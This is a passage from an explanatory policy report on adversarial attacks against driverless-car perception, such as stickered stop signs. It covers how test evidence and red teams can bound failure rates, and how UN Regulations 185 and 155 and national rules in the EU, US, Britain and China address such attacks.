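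The method is useful against attackers because it separates two questions that most attack studies mix, namely which perception errors make the car unsafe and whether an attack can cause them. For a stop sign, the search could find the shortest gap in detections that makes the car cross the line. The perception team would then have to show that no attack in its specified set can produce such a gap. If someone invents a new kind of attack, the planner result still holds, and only the perception team has to repeat its work. However, Sadeghi and colleagues did not test signs or false detections. Their method also needs a planner that receives a list of objects, which some single-network designs lack.

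Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues (2024), in *EMPERROR*, made the errors more realistic. They trained a generative model to imitate three modern detectors, including their false detections and mistakes that affect several objects together, and used it to search for damaging errors on recordings of real traffic. When the errors imitated one of the detectors, the planner's collision rate rose from 3.36% to 6.20% of scenes. The planner was a simple one built for research. The test was open-loop, meaning that the team checked each planned path against the recorded positions of other vehicles without letting the car drive.

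Other work extends the idea in different directions:

- *SafePlanner* (2026) tests planners directly, including for excessive caution such as stopping indefinitely, and notes that they have received less attention than perception.
- *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) puts missed detections and measurement noise into a mathematical analysis of the car's control.
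- *Driving in Corner Case* (2025) gives single-network systems realistic generated images in a closed loop, but its "adversarial" element is the movement of other vehicles.

### What 3,000 clean approaches can prove

Suppose a car passes altered stop signs on a test track 3,000 times and stops every time. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean approaches in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a simple rule:

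p ≈ 3/n

With n = 3,000, the maker can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%. This holds only if the approaches are independent and come from the same mix of signs, stickers, light and weather that the claim covers.

Random tests can miss the rare input that an attacker would look for. Suppose that one of 10,000 possible sticker designs hides a road sign from every car. A maker that tests 3,000 of the designs at random has a 70% chance of missing it. The maker could still truthfully claim a low failure rate, because the rate over all the designs is 0.01%. But an attacker who finds that one design can make every passing car miss the sign.

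The same limit applies to millions of safe miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports an independent study of about 50 million driverless miles that found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Loupia's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026) reports that by September, Waymo's cars had been in 841 fewer injury crashes over 271 million miles than human drivers would have been. For attacks, however, n is the number of altered signs the cars have encountered, which nobody knows. If they had encountered ten and stopped at all of them, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26%.

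An overall average can hide a weakness even when nobody is attacking. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Waymo paused driverless freeway rides across the United States after repeated incidents in construction zones.

Simulation makes it easy to run many tests, but the real car may not behave as the simulated one did. Suppose a maker picks 30 simulated stops at random, repeats them on a track, and the car stops every time. By the same rule, the real car could still fail to stop in up to about 10% of the cases where the simulated car stopped. The maker would need more track runs to lower that figure, because more simulated runs don't test whether the simulation matches the real car.

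### Evidence that does not depend on random draws

Without a random sample of attacks to test against, a maker can instead declare an attacker model, which states what the attacker knows, can reach and can change. In the robot-car study, the declared attacker already had access to the software, so readers can tell that most of the results do not apply to an attacker who can only place stickers. An attacker model sets the scope of a safety claim but is not evidence that the car resists any attack.

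Within that scope, a search with a stated budget can support the claim that a particular method found no failure with a given amount of information and number of attempts. Hanselmann and colleagues allowed up to 100 steps in each of five attempts per scene, and limited how unusual the errors could be. Loosening that limit from one standard deviation to three raised the collision rate from 4.47% to 6.20%, so a result is hard to interpret without its limits. The maker should also show that the search can find failures, by running it on an older version with a known weakness. If the search takes 200 attempts to find the old weakness and finds nothing in 20,000 on the new version, that is reasonable evidence of improvement.

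An automated search tries only the kinds of change its designers included. An independent red team, a group of outsiders who try to make the car fail, may think of others. The team needs freedom to design its own attacks. Published stop-sign patterns caused no violations in simulation but became effective once researchers aimed them at the car's braking distance, so a team limited to the original patterns would have missed this weakness.

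Two red teams that work separately can also give a rough estimate of how many weaknesses remain unfound. If one team finds ten weaknesses, the other finds eight, and four are the same, a method biologists use to count animals puts the total at 10 × 8 / 4 = 20. The teams have found 14 between them, so about six remain. The true number is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the easy ones. Red-team results can therefore support a claim that capable people with a stated amount of time and access found certain weaknesses and that the maker fixed them, but they can't support a claim that no weaknesses are left.

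This evidence applies only to the version of the software that was tested. After an update, the maker has to search again for stickers that fool the new model. Driving past the old stickers again is not enough, because they were computed for the old model.

Repeating all 3,000 approaches on a track would take 250 hours at five minutes each. A maker could instead run the full search in simulation after every update and use the track for the cases in which the simulated car came closest to crossing the line. *Fail2Drive* (2026), a simulated driving test, pairs each unusual route with a normal one at the same place and with the same traffic, although it does not claim that its results transfer directly to real roads. A maker could compare versions in the same way, with an altered sign on one route and a clean sign on the other, to tell whether an update had made the car worse at resisting the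 attack or worse at stopping in general.

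## What regulators require and what companies publish

Carmakers can test each software version against altered road signs to find out whether an update has made their cars easier to fool. Countries differ on whether carmakers must run such tests or share the results. National rules for driverless cars developed separately until 24 June 2026, when the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body in Geneva, adopted the first global rules.

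### The UN rules on automated driving

The forum adopted the same technical requirements under two treaties because not every country belongs to both. UN Regulation No. 185 comes under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise each other's type approvals. In a type approval, a public authority checks a vehicle model before the maker may sell it. According to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026), a maker that builds driverless cars in one member country can sell them in the others without further controls.

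The United States, Canada and China are outside that agreement but belong to another from 1998, which has no mutual recognition. The version for the 1998 agreement is Global Technical Regulation No. 26. The session record in *ADS* (2026), from UNECE, the UN commission that hosts the forum, lists 12 votes in favour, counting the EU as one, and three abstentions.

Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) sent the draft to the agreement's 62 members on 30 July and gave them six months to object. The regulation takes effect at the end of that period, around 30 January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the members (at least 13) object. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, UN News expected the rules to apply about a month after the vote, which does not match the official notice.

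Both texts centre on the safety case. According to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, the law firm Sidley's analysis of the draft global regulation, the maker must argue from evidence that its automated driving system (ADS) is free from unreasonable risk. It must also run a safety management system, the procedures it uses to find hazards, control changes and learn from incidents throughout the ADS's life. Internal and independent auditors review these procedures periodically.

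The maker's safety evidence must come from simulation, test tracks and real roads, and the maker must show that its simulator is credible enough to support the conclusions the maker draws from it. An authority that doubts the evidence can ask for a demonstration or more tests. Once the cars are on the road, the maker monitors them, investigates safety-relevant events and reports them to the authorities. Each car also stores safety-related data about its driving.

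The performance requirements are in words rather than numbers, so a maker cannot look up how many altered signs its car has to recognise. One requirement is that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision". UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) includes the forum's March session record, in which a Japanese official explained that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks.

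### Which careful driver?

Regulation 185 sets a general standard that the system must be at least as safe as "a competent and careful human driver", as quoted in the British Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026). This could be strict for altered signs, because a careful driver who can still read a stickered stop sign will stop at it. But how strict it is depends on where the manufacturer makes the comparison.

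The fleet in the earlier example passes a million stop signs a day. Suppose careful human drivers would run 200 of them. The fleet normally runs one, but it runs 101 on a day when someone has altered a sign. Even that day, it runs only about half as many signs overall as the careful drivers would. At the altered sign, however, the cars fail to stop half the time, while the human drivers would almost always stop.

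A proposed amendment to UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would leave this choice to the maker. The maker would have to explain how it applies the standard, but it could combine several approaches and would not have to treat any as better than the others. An authority that wants to see the comparison at the altered sign would have to ask for it.

### Attackers in the UN texts

A general requirement can apply to attacks without mentioning them. For example, the draft global regulation requires the system to detect and respond to objects and events relevant to its driving, which include a stop sign that someone has put stickers on.

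The forum's treatment of foreseeable behaviour is less helpful here. The draft includes a table of things that pedestrians, cyclists and animals may do. This prompts a maker to consider a child running into the road, but is less likely to make it consider a sign that someone altered a week earlier. The maker has to find that hazard by asking what the cameras could misread, or through its security analysis.

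For cybersecurity, the new rules work alongside an older one, UN Regulation No. 155. *The UN GTR for ADS*, by the car-security supplier AUTOCRYPT, describes the two as consistent. A proposal for UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would change the description of a cyber incident that manufacturers must report, from a "compromised" control unit to any cybersecurity threat identified to a safety-relevant control unit. The wider wording helps because a sticker can fool a detector without compromising the computer that runs it. For a sticker to count, someone would still have to decide that it threatens that computer. The guidance could not settle this by adding a duty, because UNECE says its purpose is to explain the rules without creating new obligations.

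### An altered sign under Regulation 155

Regulation 155 is already in force. It requires a manufacturer to hold a certificate, valid for at most three years, for its cybersecurity management system, and to get an approval for each vehicle type. For each approval, it must carry out an "exhaustive" risk assessment, protect the vehicle against the risks it finds, and test that the protection works.

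A maker could argue that altered signs fall outside UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), because its definition of cybersecurity concerns threats "to electrical or electronic components". Many of the threats it lists involve servers, messages, software updates or diagnostic ports. A closer match is interference with "short range wireless systems or sensors", listed under a heading about the car's external connections. Lidar spoofing fits this entry reasonably well, because the attacker sends laser light into the sensor, but a sign altered with stickers does not fit easily, because nothing interferes with the camera itself.

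The argument for including altered signs is stronger. The regulation's definition of a threat covers any potential cause of an unwanted incident that may harm someone. The maker must consider "any other relevant risk" besides those on the list, and an authority must refuse approval if the assessment is not exhaustive. Researchers have been publishing attacks on road signs since 2017. The maker of a driverless car that reads signs by camera would find it hard to explain why these attacks are irrelevant.

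The attack can be included in the assessment and still go untested. The authority tests a sample of the maker's security measures and concentrates on the risks that the assessment rates as high. If a maker rates altered signs as a low risk because an attacker has to visit each junction in person, the authority may approve the car without driving it past an altered sign. The authority can also sample lower risks, but it would have to see a reason to.

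Before granting its first approval, each authority must upload its assessment methods and criteria to a shared database, in enough detail for other authorities to understand the minimum performance it expects. The others then have 14 days to comment. If one authority set a minimum for altered signs, the others would see it and could question why their own criteria had none.

After approval, the maker must keep monitoring for attacks. At least once a year, it must report new ones to the authority and confirm that its protections still work. This duty is easier to fulfil for break-ins that leave traces in a car's logs than for a hidden stop sign, which may leave no trace except the camera images.

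### Attacks through the fleet operator

In April 2026, Britain pointed out another gap in Regulation 155. The regulation requires manufacturers to manage risks from their suppliers, but not from customers such as a company that buys driverless cars to run a taxi service. According to UNECE's *UN R155* (2026), the new ADS rules allow such an operator to shut down the driving system remotely. If someone hacked the operator, the cars might accept requests the operator never authorised.

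Britain proposed that manufacturers identify these risks, tell operators about them, and set out minimum security controls for the workstations that connect to the cars. It suggested doing this through the regulation's annex of threats and protections.

The proposal concerns computers, but it also matters for altered signs. In the earlier junction example, when the car's camera failed, it relied on a map, an alert to staff and the rerouting of other cars. An operator may be responsible for some or all of these. An attacker who has broken into the operator's systems could delete a stop sign from the map and then hide the real one, so that neither the map nor the camera would show it.

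Britain's October paper also suggests possible new requirements for how the system performs if remote help does not arrive, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a catalogue of vehicle rule-making documents. The San Francisco power cut showed why such requirements might be needed.

### Europe, the United States, Britain and China

The table compares what a maker has to do in each place with how far that reaches attacks on perception.

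| Place | Main route for a driverless car | Evidence on perception attacks |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Type approval by a public authority | Required through Regulation 155 if the risk assessment includes them |
| United States (federal) | The maker certifies its own vehicles | Voluntary guidance |
| Great Britain | Type approval, then authorisation by the Transport Secretary | Depends partly on an authorisation process still under development |
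| China | A national rule based on the UN draft, with more detail | The UN session records give no details |

The EU had its own rules before the UN did. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (European Commission, 2022) sets procedures and technical specifications for approving the driving systems of fully automated vehicles. In March 2026, the Commission added specifications for automated valet parking (European Commission, 2026). A new UN regulation becomes part of the EU's system when the EU publishes it in its Official Journal, and can then serve as a requirement for approval or as an alternative to EU legislation (European Commission, 2025).

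Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts to exploit their weaknesses. The attacks it lists for developers to address, where appropriate, include adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model err. The article does not apply directly to vehicles covered by type-approval law, but the Commission has to take it into account when writing new vehicle rules.

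European security officials have been paying more attention to suppliers. The NIS Cooperation Group (2026), in which EU countries coordinate on cybersecurity, listed high-risk suppliers among its top concerns in a risk assessment of connected and automated vehicles. A government might pressure a supplier to hide malicious functions in a component or an update, which would bypass many of the checks in type approval. This focus is reasonable because such an attack could reach every car of a given type at once. However, it doesn't settle what a carmaker has to show about road signs.

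In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards. Sidley noted before the June vote that the country had no federal regulation for automated driving comparable to the EU's. The US vote for the global regulation does not change this. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country is expected to start its own process for adopting the text, but may report that it cannot. Sidley thought the United States would almost certainly not copy the regulation into law. A bill in Congress, the SELF DRIVE Act, would give NHTSA more authority over automated vehicles and is intended to replace differing state rules with a federal framework.

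NHTSA is also updating its guidance on automated driving, which is voluntary, like its existing advice on altered signs. GlobalAutoRegs lists 15 possible chapters for the update, on subjects such as safety cases, remote assistance and roadworks. None has cybersecurity in its title, although the chapters on safety cases and testing could cover altered signs. The agency is taking comments until at least 31 July 2027.

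State regulators can also demand information. California's Public Utilities Commission obtained a detailed account from Waymo of how its cars behaved during the San Francisco power cut. Such an account helps people learn from a known incident, but the commission would not know to ask about an undetected attack.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 may prove more demanding. The Transport Secretary can authorise a vehicle only if it is capable of driving itself "safely and legally". A low collision rate would not be enough to show that a car meets this test, because a car that runs a readable stop sign on an empty road harms nobody but still breaks the law.

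In June 2026, the Department for Transport consulted on the safety principles that will guide these decisions. It proposed requiring automated vehicles to match careful and competent human drivers. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence wanted a higher standard, while industry respondents argued that nobody could define or measure one. The department considers cybersecurity better handled elsewhere in the framework and has yet to consult on the details of authorisation, so makers can't yet tell what evidence about attacks they will need to provide.

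China's representative told the UN working group in January that the country's regulation builds on the UN draft and adds more detailed provisions. If these include fixed tests, the Chinese rule would be worth comparing with the UN draft, but the short record in UNECE's document does not describe the provisions.

### What a company shows, and to whom

Manufacturers give much of the evidence they produce under these rules to an authority, not to the public. Regulation 155 requires the authority to keep manufacturers' trade secrets confidential. A manufacturer may also hold some of the supporting documents itself, provided it opens them for inspection at the time of approval and keeps them for at least ten years after production ends.

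Some of this secrecy is justified, because publishing a working sticker pattern would help people copy it. But without revealing a pattern, a company could publish how many altered signs it tested, who designed them, what the designers knew about the car, and on how many approaches the car failed to stop.

The public more often sees comparisons of crash rates. The Department for Transport relied on such figures from Waymo when it considered how high to set the British standard. Waymo's research found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than with human drivers over 56.7 million driverless miles. A study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims. The department concluded that current driverless services seem to perform better than the average human driver, but noted that these results come from a single operator.

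Insurance claims are a useful check on a company's own crash counts because they come from people who want compensation. But like the crash records discussed earlier, they provide little information about attacks.

Companies also describe their safeguards, as Aurora and Waymo did in their letters to Senator Markey. In a safety case, these descriptions would be claims that need evidence. To support Aurora's claim that its trucks stay safe when nobody answers a request for help, a tester could cut the connection and record what the truck does. Waymo's claim of redundancy would need tests of single attacks that could defeat several safeguards at once, such as stickers on a sign too new to be on the map.

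An outside audit can add confidence, but how much depends on what the auditor examines. An auditor of a safety management system might confirm that the company has a procedure for rating attacks, that trained staff follow it, and that their records are complete. The company could pass this audit even if its cars miss every sign with a certain sticker on it. To discover this failure, the auditor would have to test a car or review someone else's test results.

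### Should the law require an attack test?

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a Brussels group that campaigns for safer roads, has made a similar objection about traffic rules. If a car's approval covers several countries, ETSC thinks an audit is not enough to verify that the car obeys each country's rules, and wants authorities to check this on real roads in each one. The same reasoning supports driving a car past altered signs before approving it.

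A compulsory test would stop a maker from avoiding the subject by rating the attack as low risk, and would give authorities a result they could compare between cars. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Britain has found that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no provision for assessing them.

Even a short test can reveal a serious weakness. If a sticker makes a car fail to stop on half its approaches, and the approaches are independent, the car has only a 3% chance of stopping five times in a row. But showing that failures are rare can take thousands of approaches without a failure, as in the earlier test-track example.

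The main argument against a test written into law is that makers would design their cars to pass it. The defence experiments described earlier showed that training a detector on one type of attack can make it more vulnerable to another. A maker that trained its model on the stickers used in the test could pass with a car that was easier to fool in other ways. Attackers could also read the list of tested attacks, and would choose one that was not on it.

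Motor vehicle officials and the industry have both supported flexible rules. The AAMVA (2026), an association of North American vehicle administrators, told NHTSA that it supported the draft's focus on performance instead of prescription. After the June vote, trade groups for carmakers and suppliers praised the safety-case approach for combining safety with room for innovation. They have an interest in avoiding fixed tests, but they are right that a list of stickers to test against would soon be out of date.

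A Dutch proposal would take this flexibility further. As GlobalAutoRegs summarises it, authorities would assess how a company manages its data, models and updates, rather than require AI tests for each product and a new approval whenever a model changes. A company could then correct a weakness quickly. But for attacks on perception, the proposal would remove a check when the car needs one, because a retrained model may fail on stickers that the old model handled.

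The safety-case approach also has a weakness, which its supporters tend to overlook, in that the maker chooses the claims and the authority has to notice if an important one is missing. If a maker read Regulation 155 narrowly and compared only the car's average performance with a careful driver's, its safety case would include few stop-sign attacks.

Without prescribing specific attacks to test, the law could instead require every safety case for a car that reads signs by camera to include a claim about altered signs and state which attackers the claim covers. An independent team would then design new alterations for each car, without showing them to the maker beforehand, and count the approaches at normal road speeds in which the car failed to stop. The maker would have to explain any failures and arrange another search for alterations that cause them after a major change to the model.

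Such a team would need access to the car's perception model. Without it, the test might be too easy to pass. In the roof-top tests of production cars, most patterns developed on substitute models had no effect. An authority that tested this way might pass most cars, even though an attacker who had obtained the software could attack them much more effectively.

Authorities that apply Regulation 155 can already test a vehicle's security measures by sampling, so they may not need a new law to add altered signs to the sample and publish the method through the shared database. This would be harder in the United States, where federal law requires vehicle standards to be specific and objective, as Sidley points out. A test whose contents change each time would be difficult to write in that form.

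The choice will matter more if companies replace separate perception and planning software with a single AI model. Japan has asked the UN working group to consider whether such systems need their own requirements. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary of Japan's paper, these systems can depend less on detailed maps, and investigators may struggle to find out why one made a particular decision. When a sign has been altered, the car could therefore lack the most useful cross-check on its camera, and an auditor could lack a list of detected objects to examine. Testers would then have few ways to find out whether the car stops, other than driving the whole car past a sign it has never seen.
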